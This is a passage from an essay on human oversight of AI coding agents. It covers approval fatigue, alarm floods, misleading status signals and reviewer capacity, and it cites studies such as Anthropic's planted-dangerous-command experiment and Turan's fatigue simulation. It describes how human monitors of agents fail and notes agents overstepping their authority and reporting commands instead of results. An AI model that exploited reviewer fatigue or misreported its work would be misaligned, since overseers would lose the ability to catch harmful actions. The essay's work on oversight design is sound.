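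The model also assumes that payments are never negative. A $2,500 fine for each missed error would motivate the reviewer as well as the bonus does and cost the employer far less, but few people would sign such a contract. In ordinary jobs, the risk of dismissal provides some of the same motivation. Professional pride does too, though the model leaves it out. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

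According to Knowledge at Wharton, a firm might rationally respond to the paradox by delaying adoption of the AI, relying on it without human review and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Firms also benefit from AI with predictable weaknesses, because reviewers then know where to look. If all the errors fall within an identifiable tenth of the items, the error rate in that tenth is ten times the average, and the reward needed for each catch is a tenth as large. This is another reason to value agents that are less confident when they are more likely to be wrong.

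Yin and colleagues propose that the employer deliberately make the AI give wrong answers on a small share of items and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one they correct. The incentive to check then depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the AI makes. With planted errors in one item in 20, a $50 bonus would be enough in the example above, however good the AI became. In tests on survey and protein data, their method cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70 to 80%, but they simulated the reviewers' behaviour with a formula. Planting errors also gives the reviewer extra work without making real errors any more common, so it makes sense only if catching the real ones is worth that work.

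### Do people respond to these incentives?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested a similar prediction on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés with help from an AI. Recruiters with a higher-quality AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with a lower-quality one. This is fairly direct evidence that a better AI can lead to worse decisions, at least in one task over a short period.

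The drop in effort may also be sudden. In one version of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people work at full effort until the AI's reliability passes a threshold, then cut back. The threshold depends on how much their effort produces relative to the burden of making it. If that ratio is ten to one, they cut back at 90% reliability. A firm whose reviewers were diligent when the AI was 85% reliable could not assume they would stay diligent after an upgrade.

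Workers who check an AI less as it improves may be right to do so. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited capacity between checking each project and completing more projects. In their model, if workers judge the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves their combined output, because they move effort to where it does more good. If they overestimate the AI, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes the output worse. If they underestimate it, output still improves, but more slowly.

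### When a lapse costs little

The same formula can show whether checking a technically safe system is worthwhile. If an uncaught failure costs the owner L, a check is worthwhile only when p × d × L is greater than c. Suppose a failed overnight run wastes $20 of computing and delay, and a check again costs $2 and catches 80% of failures. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than one run in eight fails. If one in 1,000 fails, checking 1,000 runs costs $2,000 and saves $16 on average.

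If each failure cost $1 million, checking would pay off even if only one run in 400,000 failed. Most research on vigilance and complacency concerns systems with losses closer to this size, such as aircraft and nuclear plants, where an operator's lapse can cause a disaster. In a safe system, an operator who stops watching may be making the same choice the owner would.

Live watching looks even worse. Suppose the team's 20 agents stall without any signal once in every 100 agent-nights, or about once every five nights. Someone watching for eight hours a night would spend 40 hours for each stall and could save at most one agent's night of work. They would also find it tiring and miss some of the stalls.

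These calculations assume someone finds the failure the next morning. If the same agent stalls every night for a month before anyone notices, the loss is much larger than $20. Checking the results briefly each day prevents most of that loss and costs a small fraction of what watching the agent would.

They also apply only while the work stays in the isolated environment. Singla and colleagues found that 2.46% of versions were vulnerable. At that rate, a $2 check that catches 80% of them is worthwhile if releasing a vulnerable version would cost more than about $100, which it easily could. The team should therefore let the agents run unwatched at night and focus on reviewing the updates before release, while keeping approval requests few enough to avoid fatigue.

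## Alarms and approval prompts

Many AI agents pause before certain actions and show an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse the action. An approval prompt is a kind of alarm because it interrupts someone's other work when something might be wrong, although usually nothing is wrong.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a group of agents takes 10,000 actions, ten of which are dangerous. A detector flags nine of the ten. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 safe actions, or about 500 of them. The share of its flags that are real is then

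9 / (9 + 499.5) = 1.8%

A person who looks into every flag finds something dangerous about once in 57 tries.

Even if the detector caught all ten dangerous actions, fewer than 2% of its flags would be real. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate because 9,990 of the actions are safe. If the detector caught nine dangerous actions, it could flag only nine safe ones, fewer than one in 1,000, for half its flags to be real. The checker for vulnerable software updates did better, with nearly a third of its alarms real, but only because vulnerable updates were about 25 times as common as dangerous actions are here.

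The detector is still useful because it narrows 10,000 actions down to 509, including nine of the ten dangerous ones. But the people who review its flags will find that nearly all of them are false alarms.

### How people respond to false alarms

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance with a warning system, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance on it, which is carrying on with other work when no alarm sounds, assuming all is well. An operator using the detector above has much better grounds for reliance than for compliance, because only about one in 9,500 unflagged actions is dangerous, while 56 of every 57 flags are false.

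False alarms mainly erode compliance. People who have investigated dozens of false alarms respond to the next alarm slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Misses mainly erode reliance, because operators who know the system can miss a fault start checking for themselves. In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task while an imperfect automatic aid monitored a system. False alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, while misses appeared to reduce only reliance.

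Ignoring alarms can be a mistake even when nearly all of them are false. Suppose about 1 alarm in 57 is real, checking one costs $2, and checking always reveals any real danger. Checking is then worthwhile whenever a dangerous action would cost more than about $113. But operators learn from experience to ignore alarms, because dismissing every one is right about 56 times out of 57.

A plant operator can ignore an alarm by doing nothing, but when an agent asks for approval, it stays stuck until the developer responds. Developers who have stopped taking prompts seriously therefore approve them, and their approvals look the same in the records as careful ones.

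### Milford Haven and the limits on alarm rates

On 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. A valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose only outlet was the pressure relief system. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, concludes that an excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The other failures it lists include poor maintenance, control screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

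HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes "a barrage of alarms for five hours" before a plant explosion. Many of them may well have been true, since a storm had disrupted the plant. True alarms, like false ones, can overwhelm people if enough arrive at once.

Industrial standards now set limits on how many alarms an operator should receive. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, collects limits from the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and the British guide EEMUA 191. While a plant runs steadily, each operator should get an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, and more than two is poor. During an upset, an operator should get at most ten alarms in any ten minutes. Anything above that is an alarm flood, and a plant should spend less than 1% of its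 time in one.

ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021) notes that EEMUA 191 contains no mandatory requirements, so a plant cannot claim to comply with it. The EEMUA limits above come from the 2013 edition, and EEMUA (2024) has since issued a fourth edition.

*Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, by Hollifield, a consultant and member of the committee behind ISA-18.2, puts the acceptable load at about 150 alarms a day and the most an operator can manage at about 300. These limits reflect how long it takes to notice an alarm, find the cause, decide what to do, do it, and check whether it worked. Restarting a stopped pump is much quicker than dealing with an overfilling tank that has three inlets and three outlets. For the tank, the operator may have to compare all six flows to find the cause, and might manage only a few such alarms in an hour.

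Alarm floods can also occur when the average rate is acceptable. Hollifield describes a week that averaged 138 alarms a day, within the target, but included 118 alarms in one 40-minute period and 134 in a 30-minute period. Even an operator who could handle ten alarms every ten minutes would have missed 182 of those 252 alarms.

Approval prompts can arrive much faster than this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which would be six times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. The reasoning behind the industrial limits still applies, though the limits themselves don't carry over directly, because a plant alarm can take ten minutes to deal with and many prompts take a few seconds. If it takes 30 seconds to read a command and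 work out what it will do, someone who gets a prompt every ten seconds can read only a third of them properly, and has no time left for other work.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they answer many approval prompts. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share who became less careful is higher, because the answers were self-reported.

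Some users switch the prompts off with a setting called "YOLO mode", which lets an agent do anything without asking. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed. These users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompts gave people too little information to judge the request. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any code, so a developer could read the prompt carefully and still not know what they were approving.

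Developers who carefully review their agents' code are not much more careful with approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands, without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

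Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. Most of the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly.

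Quick approval is sometimes reasonable. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment, where a bad command can do little damage. We can't tell from a survey how many of the careless approvals were made in such environments.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who judged every prompt perfectly would approve 99.9% of them.

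When the same agent presents a plan for approval, users reject 39%. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is probably part of the explanation, but a plan is also easier to disagree with, since a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34% did when it was about to run a risky command. Users can usually spot a misunderstanding from a plan, but rarely from a single command. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore suggests that people who approve almost every command will still refuse a request when it gives them something to judge, though it doesn't measure fatigue.

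### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Testing whether people notice dangerous requests requires planting some, as in an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

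The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, in which an automated reviewer checks each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
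| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both a tester and the automated reviewer to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the automated reviewer stopped alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only 5% of the ones it missed. A tired human therefore adds little protection as a backup, at least when shown the same prompts.

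The testers also did worse as they saw more prompts. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, although Anthropic doesn't say that it randomized where the dangerous prompts appeared. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

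However, fatigue within the session can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. They may have arrived with a habit of approving, failed to understand the commands, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

The last possibility seriously limits the experiment. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a deleted file would not have affected them, and people may be more careful with their own work. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which often makes people more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default on most of its plans.

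The announcement doesn't give the rate at which the automated reviewer blocked the testers' harmless commands. That rate matters when dangerous commands are rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer mistakenly blocks 1% of the safe ones, about 92% of its blocks will be false alarms. These would take less of the user's attention than false prompts do, because the agent can often find another way to continue without asking.

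Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and the people who used auto mode may have differed from the others in experience or in the kind of work they did.

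In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims.

In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority went ahead because a person explicitly approved them at the time. Having people write rules in advance blocked less overreach than having them approve each action or having a model review it. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which brought the prompts back.

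### Why asking about everything can be less safe

If people become less careful with each prompt, an unnecessary question makes the answers to later questions less reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the consequences. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that reach a chosen threshold go to a human reviewer, and the rest run without review. The reviewer's reliability is the probability of catching a dangerous action, and it depends on ℓ, the number of requests the reviewer has received so far:

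r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests up to which the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Each further request lowers the share caught by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 60% by the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 hand-labelled actions, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Varying the threshold changes how many actions go to the reviewer. For each capacity, the safest share was well below 100%:

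| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, asking about every action lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous ones. Asking about only 64% of actions lets through about 35, even though some dangerous actions run without anyone seeing them.

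Under the formula, the reviewer's reliability over all 125 requests adds up to about 61, equivalent to 61 perfect reviews. Over 80 requests, or 64% of the actions, it adds up to about 52. Dropping 45 requests therefore loses the equivalent of only nine perfect reviews and raises average reliability from just under half to almost two-thirds.

In the simulation, this helps only if the guard is better than chance at choosing safe actions to drop from review. If it dropped 45 actions at random, the reviewer would catch fewer dangerous ones than before, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one in five.

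Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The shape of the result follows from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges, and the percentages depend on the chosen capacity, slope and floor. If the reviewer never tired, asking about everything would be the safest policy.

Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of how far the curve may be from reality. Its testers also got worse as prompts accumulated, but even at the start they blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands, less than the 20% that Turan's reviewer catches when exhausted. Turan's reviewer also never recovers, whereas Mackworth's observers recovered after a half-hour break.

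The actions were also unusual. Two-thirds were dangerous, because Turan chose hard cases. Turan alone decided the labels used to score the results, and when a language model labelled the same actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. The table is therefore a poor guide to how many dangerous actions would get through in ordinary work.

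Still, the formula can illustrate the effect of false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 receives the 509 flags from the earlier detector in one long stretch, with the nine real ones spread evenly among them. By Turan's formula, the reviewer would catch only two or three of the nine. If the detector flagged the same nine dangerous actions but only 0.5% of safe actions instead of 5%, there would be 59 flags, and the reviewer would catch about seven of the nine because they would be less tired.

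### When a question is worth the interruption

A risk score measures how dangerous an action might be, but not whether a person's answer would improve the outcome. In the late 1990s Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed that a system should interrupt a person only when the expected benefit of their answer outweighs the disruption. One of his test cases was a program that read incoming email and decided whether to offer help with scheduling a meeting.

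For an agent that can either ask or continue with its best guess, a simple version of the rule is to ask only if

(a − h) × L > c

where a is the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, h is the probability that the person's answer is wrong, L is the loss from a wrong choice, and c is the cost of asking.

Suppose one of the team's 20 agents finds two newer versions of a library. One only fixes bugs, and the other is a major release that would require changes to the team's code. The agent prefers the bug fix but sees a 30% chance that the team wants the major release. A wrong choice wastes the night's run, which costs $20. Answering takes the operator 15 minutes, or $15 at $60 an hour, and the operator would get it wrong 10% of the time. The expected gain from asking is

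(0.3 − 0.1) × $20 = $4

With only two options, the agent's preferred guess can't be wrong more than half the time, so asking can't gain more than $8. Asking costs $15, so this question is never worth asking. The agent should install the bug fix and note its choice for the morning.

If the update went straight into the live product and a wrong choice could cause a $5,000 outage, the expected gain would be $1,000, and the agent should clearly ask. With the same probabilities, asking becomes worthwhile once a wrong choice costs more than $75. If the question also interrupted other work and the operator needed ten minutes to resume it, that threshold would rise to $125.

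Fatigue reduces the gain by making the operator's answers worse. If the operator has already answered dozens of questions and now gets one in four wrong, the expected gain from the library question falls from $4 to $1. An operator who is wrong more often than the agent makes things worse by answering. Each question also leaves the operator with less attention for the next one, and c should include that loss. Turan suggests, as future work, a guard that decides whether to ask based on the expected benefit of a review and how much attention the reviewer has left.

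A permission prompt can change what happens only if the person might refuse. Users of Anthropic's agent refuse 3% of the time, so routine prompts rarely change what happens. If the person will approve whatever the prompt contains, asking has no value, however dangerous the action is. HSE similarly says that every industrial alarm should be useful to the operator and have a defined response.

The questions developers want to be asked fit the rule better. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, where a mistake can do serious damage. And 57% wanted a check-in when their instructions were ambiguous, which is when the agent is most likely to guess wrong.

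The rule depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. An agent that has misunderstood its task will probably underestimate how likely it is to be wrong, and may also underestimate the harm a mistake would do. The team can cover the worst cases by deciding in advance which actions always need approval and which are forbidden. Many practitioners already set such limits. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights.

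## Unclear status signals

Apart from approval prompts, most messages from a system only report its condition, through a light, a dashboard entry or a line in a morning summary. Operators spend very little attention on a status signal they can act on directly. If the signal is ambiguous, the operator has to investigate before doing anything else, even when nothing is wrong.

A status signal is clear if it lets an operator tell apart the states that call for different actions. A dashboard is unclear if it shows an agent as "active" both when it is working and when it is waiting for an answer, because only the waiting agent needs a person. The signal doesn't have to distinguish downloading a package from running tests if the operator would leave the agent alone in both cases. A developer repairing the agent might need that distinction, so the same signal can be clear to one person and unclear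 to another.

### Commands and results

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed to release pressure, then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the valve's light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed.

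They also worried that the cooling system was filling with water, so they cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if they had not cut the supply, even with the valve stuck open. The light was only one of several causes. The operators overlooked other signs of the leak, their training was poor, and the emergency procedure for a stuck valve left out a crucial fact about it.

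The commission found that the plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. When the valve stuck open again, the light failed to reveal it because it was wired to show the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position.

*MIL-STD-1472F*, an older edition of the US military's standard for designing equipment around its users, requires lights to "display equipment response and not merely control position". For a valve, that means measuring whether it has moved or, better, whether anything is flowing through it. At the Milford Haven refinery, the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut.

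An AI agent's status report can mislead the operator if it's based on the command the agent ran rather than the result. Suppose an agent runs an installation command and reports "library updated" without checking. The command may have failed or installed a different version from the one the agent requested. If the agent reads the installed version number and reports that instead, the operator doesn't have to look it up.

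A signal can also be accurate but out of date. At Three Mile Island, the printer that listed alarms fell hours behind events and at one point jammed. Each line was presumably correct for the time it described, but the operators needed to know the plant's current state. Unless a dashboard shows the time of its last update, one that stopped updating hours ago looks the same as one that is current.

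### Hidden modes

The same command can have different results depending on what mode a system is in. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied this problem in airliners with highly automated cockpits. They defined mode awareness as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what automated systems do. Mode awareness is harder to maintain when the automation can change modes without a direct instruction, for example when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude.

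In one study, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated mission containing events chosen to test their understanding of the automation. During an aborted takeoff, 13 of the 20 did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the engines, so they didn't disconnect it. Only four managed the automation without error, and one of those was following standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. Some pilots could explain the settings afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it.

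These were deliberately awkward situations, so the results don't show how often pilots lose track of modes on an ordinary flight. But the problem also occurs outside simulators. Sarter and Woods describe how a pilot approaching Bangalore in 1990 put an aircraft into a mode called "open descent" without realising it. Selecting a lower altitude didn't normally trigger this mode, but it did when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. The engines went to idle and the aircraft descended too steeply. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

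Another cockpit used one display for two kinds of descent target. A pilot could enter either a vertical speed of 2,500 feet a minute or a path angled 2.5 degrees downwards, and the two looked almost the same. At 140 knots, an aircraft on a 2.5-degree path descends about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who meant to set the angle but was in vertical-speed mode could descend four times as fast as intended. The display indicated the mode, but the pilot had to remember to check it.

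The team's agents could have a similar problem if they sometimes install updates and sometimes only propose them. "Version 4.2 selected" could then mean either that the update was installed or that it was only proposed. If the message includes the mode, as in "version 4.2 proposed, not installed", the operator doesn't have to remember which mode the agent is in.

Sarter and Woods attribute the pilots' difficulties to gaps in their understanding as well as to opaque displays. Their first remedy is fewer and simpler modes, though they recognise that customers want different features. They also recommend training that lets pilots use their knowledge under pressure, and displays that show what the automation has done and will do next.

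### Too much automation or too little feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed such accidents on poor feedback rather than too much automation. His paper, published in a Royal Society journal in 1990, describes a Boeing 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The crew then had too little time to work out what was wrong, and the plane fell 31,500 feet before they regained control.

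Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed control to a first officer instead of an autopilot. The first officer would probably have mentioned needing more and more correction to keep the plane level, and the crew would have started looking for the cause. The captain is out of the control loop in both cases, but hears about the trouble only when the first officer is flying.

Norman also described a case in which the same lack of feedback occurred without automation. In 1979, a commuter plane crashed while landing on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated. The first officer had told him the approach was too low and got no reply, but this captain rarely replied. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground.

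The Cape Cod crash supports Norman's claim that this kind of failure can happen without automation. It also weakens his thought experiment, because it shows that a human colleague may not speak up or be heard. A few well-chosen accidents cannot show how many others had poor feedback as their main cause.

Norman acknowledged that the crews had some information, since an autopilot physically turns the control wheel as it compensates. This cue was in view but too subtle to rely on. When he took part in an informal simulator replay of a similar incident, involving a fuel leak, the second officer missed the turned wheel despite having read the accident report.

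Norman suggests that designers leave out feedback because the automation works without it. A designer asked to build a device that keeps a plane level is finished once the plane stays level. Norman thought automation should comment on unusual conditions as a good crew member does, without nagging, but nobody knew how to build such a system in general.

Today's AI agents can tell their users, "I have retried this 40 times, which is unusual." But Wilmers and colleagues found at Anthropic that agents already write more than their users have time to read, so agents that follow Norman's remedy have to select what they report. The autopilot's crew needed one remark about the growing correction, which a running commentary on every adjustment might have hidden.

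### When "passed" covers both good and bad code

A program can finish running without doing its job, and code can pass its tests while containing a mistake, so "done" and "passed" are often unclear signals. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people cope with a passed check that may hide a mistake.

Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two it visibly failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants were warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, test it and question the agent.

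Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. After 34 (79%) of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at four or five out of five. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they resolved one, so asking a reviewer "are you sure?" would have revealed little.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but they often checked the wrong thing. One task was to add up a member's charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose the mistake, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

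Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect after finding it, and more skilled programmers also found more defects, so five more minutes would not necessarily have been enough to resolve the missed ones.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short while. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because the second group contained only six people.

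Participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure. If the extra care had simply worn off, their success rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Chance or differences between participants probably explain part of the drop. Feedback on results may work better. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may also have helped.

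The 39% figure is not a reliable general detection rate. Detection ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks seemed unimportant. A third of the tasks also contained a silent defect, probably a far higher share than a developer would meet in ordinary work.

Still, the experiment shows that an unclear signal gives people more to check. Correct code and silently defective code both produced "passed", so participants had to find out for themselves which needed repair. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools could report what a passed check establishes and which requirements it leaves untested. They did not test this idea, but "passed: charges and cancellations; not tested: refunds" would have pointed participants to the right test.

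### Requests that all sound urgent

The signals discussed so far concern one system at a time. An operator with several agents also has to decide which to deal with first. If every request sounds alike, the operator has to judge the urgency of each one. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who describes this problem in terms of juice boxes and bleeding fingers.

Suppose that one of the team's eight 15-minute questions is holding up a release planned for noon. If all eight are labeled "input needed" and the operator takes them in random order, they will answer an average of 3.5 others first, which delays the urgent one by about 52 minutes. In the worst case, the delay is an hour and 45 minutes. Skimming all eight first, at perhaps three minutes each, would take 24 minutes every morning, even when nothing is urgent.

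Having the agents label their own requests "urgent" helps only if they judge urgency well. Hochstein links this difficulty to a paper in which Gary Klein, David Woods and others argued more than 20 years ago that an automated team member needs a model of the people it works with. An agent that doesn't know what its operator is doing can't judge whether to interrupt. It may also not know about the other seven questions, so it can't compare its own with them.

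Agents can more easily report facts that help an operator compare requests, such as what is waiting for the answer and when the delay will start to matter. A note like "Needed by noon for the release" lets the operator, or a simple sorting rule, put that question first. *MIL-STD-1472F* takes a similar approach with colours, reserving flashing red for emergencies that need immediate action and using yellow for marginal conditions and unexpected delays. The scheme works only as long as nobody uses flashing red for minor matters.

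### The dark cockpit

A display can make problems stand out by showing nothing when all is well. Many airliners follow a convention called the dark cockpit, in which an unlit panel means everything is normal. A pilot can check dozens of systems at a glance and easily notice a single light.

The convention is hard to apply to equipment that has more than one normal state. In *Dark cockpit philosophy*, on a pilots' forum, freshgasflow (2012) asked what to do about a coffee maker, which may properly be on or off. By the definition of a clear signal, it needs a light only if someone would act differently on knowing its state, for example because they have to switch it off before landing. For such equipment, *MIL-STD-1472F* provides white lights, which indicate a condition that is neither right nor wrong.

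A more serious difficulty is that a dark panel can also mean the lamp has burned out. The first officer in the Cape Cod crash faced the same ambiguity, because the captain rarely answered and silence could therefore mean the captain was either well or unconscious. The dark cockpit needs a way to distinguish a failed indicator from a system that is working normally.

*MIL-STD-1472F* allows an unlit indicator to mean "ready" only if the operator can easily test the lamp and its circuit, and only if nothing depends on noticing the change quickly. It also requires incandescent indicators to have two lamps or two filaments, so that when one fails, the light dims noticeably instead of going out.

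Airbus cockpits have a switch that lights all the indicators at once. In the forum thread *Airbus Annunciator light test*, a pilot who had worked for two airlines had never seen a checklist that specified when to use it. Many colleagues used it before the first flight of the day anyway, and another poster wondered whether maintenance staff did the test. The thread is only a few pilots' recollections, but it illustrates that an indicator test helps only if somebody runs it. The test also doesn't check the sensors behind the lamps.

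The team could use the same convention by having its monitoring software send a message only when an agent has a problem. Nobody would receive a message on most nights, but nobody would receive one if the software crashed either. Suppose a working monitor would report a problem on about one night in 20. The chance of 60 quiet nights in a row is then 0.95 to the power of 60, or less than 5%, so after two months of silence the team should suspect the monitor. It would be better to detect a crash sooner by triggering a test message every week or using a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence indicates failure.

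### Rewriting the morning status line

Suppose the team's 20 agents finish their night's work and the operator finds this message:

> Overnight run complete. Agents done: 20/20. Errors: 0.

The script that writes it counts an agent as done when its program has ended for any reason, and it counts only the errors that agents report. All of the following are consistent with the message:

| What happened | Agents | What the operator should do |
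|---|---:|---|
| Installed an update that passed its tests | 9 | Review it before release |
| Stopped with a question | 8 | Answer it |
| Found nothing to update | 2 | Nothing |
| Crashed without reporting an error | 1 | Find the cause and restart it |

An operator who trusts the message will miss eight questions and a crash. One who doesn't trust it has to open all 20 agents' records to find out which of four things happened. At two minutes each, this takes 40 minutes. A clearer message would be:

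> This is the status at 06:00 for the night of 3–4 December. 9 updated, passed tests and are awaiting review. 8 stopped with questions, and 1 of these (the payments library) is needed by noon. 2 had nothing to update. 1 (the image library) crashed at 02:14.

If this message names the agents in each group, the operator can skip all 20 checks. The operator still has to open 18 of the records to review updates, answer questions and deal with the crash, and would have needed to do some of the reading in those two-minute checks anyway. The message therefore saves between four minutes, for the two agents that need nothing, and the full 40. Answering the questions still takes two hours, but the operator can start with the only one that matters before noon.

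The message also has to be based on the right evidence. The script should read the installed version before reporting "updated", and it should report "passed tests" only if some tests ran, because a run with no tests also has no failures. The time shows whether the message is current. To report the crash, the script has to detect that an agent's program ended without leaving a result.

If these changes take a developer four hours, they save that much time in six mornings at the higher estimate and 60 at the lower one. An operator who has been misled by the old message may keep opening all 20 records for a while, and the team saves no time until the operator stops doing so.

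## Records that exist but reach nobody

According to the rewritten morning message, nine agents installed updates that passed their tests. Suppose one of them maintained five libraries. It updated four, skipped the fifth because the new version conflicted with another package, and wrote the reason in its log. The message is accurate, but the operator doesn't know about the skipped library.

The log entry is an unsurfaced record, which is information that a system has stored but that nobody sees unless they look for it. If the agent had skipped the library without writing anything down, the record would have been missing. If the message had listed the library as "processed", it would have been an unclear signal, because the word could mean either updated or skipped. If the message had reported the skip and the operator had dismissed it, it would have been an ignored alarm.

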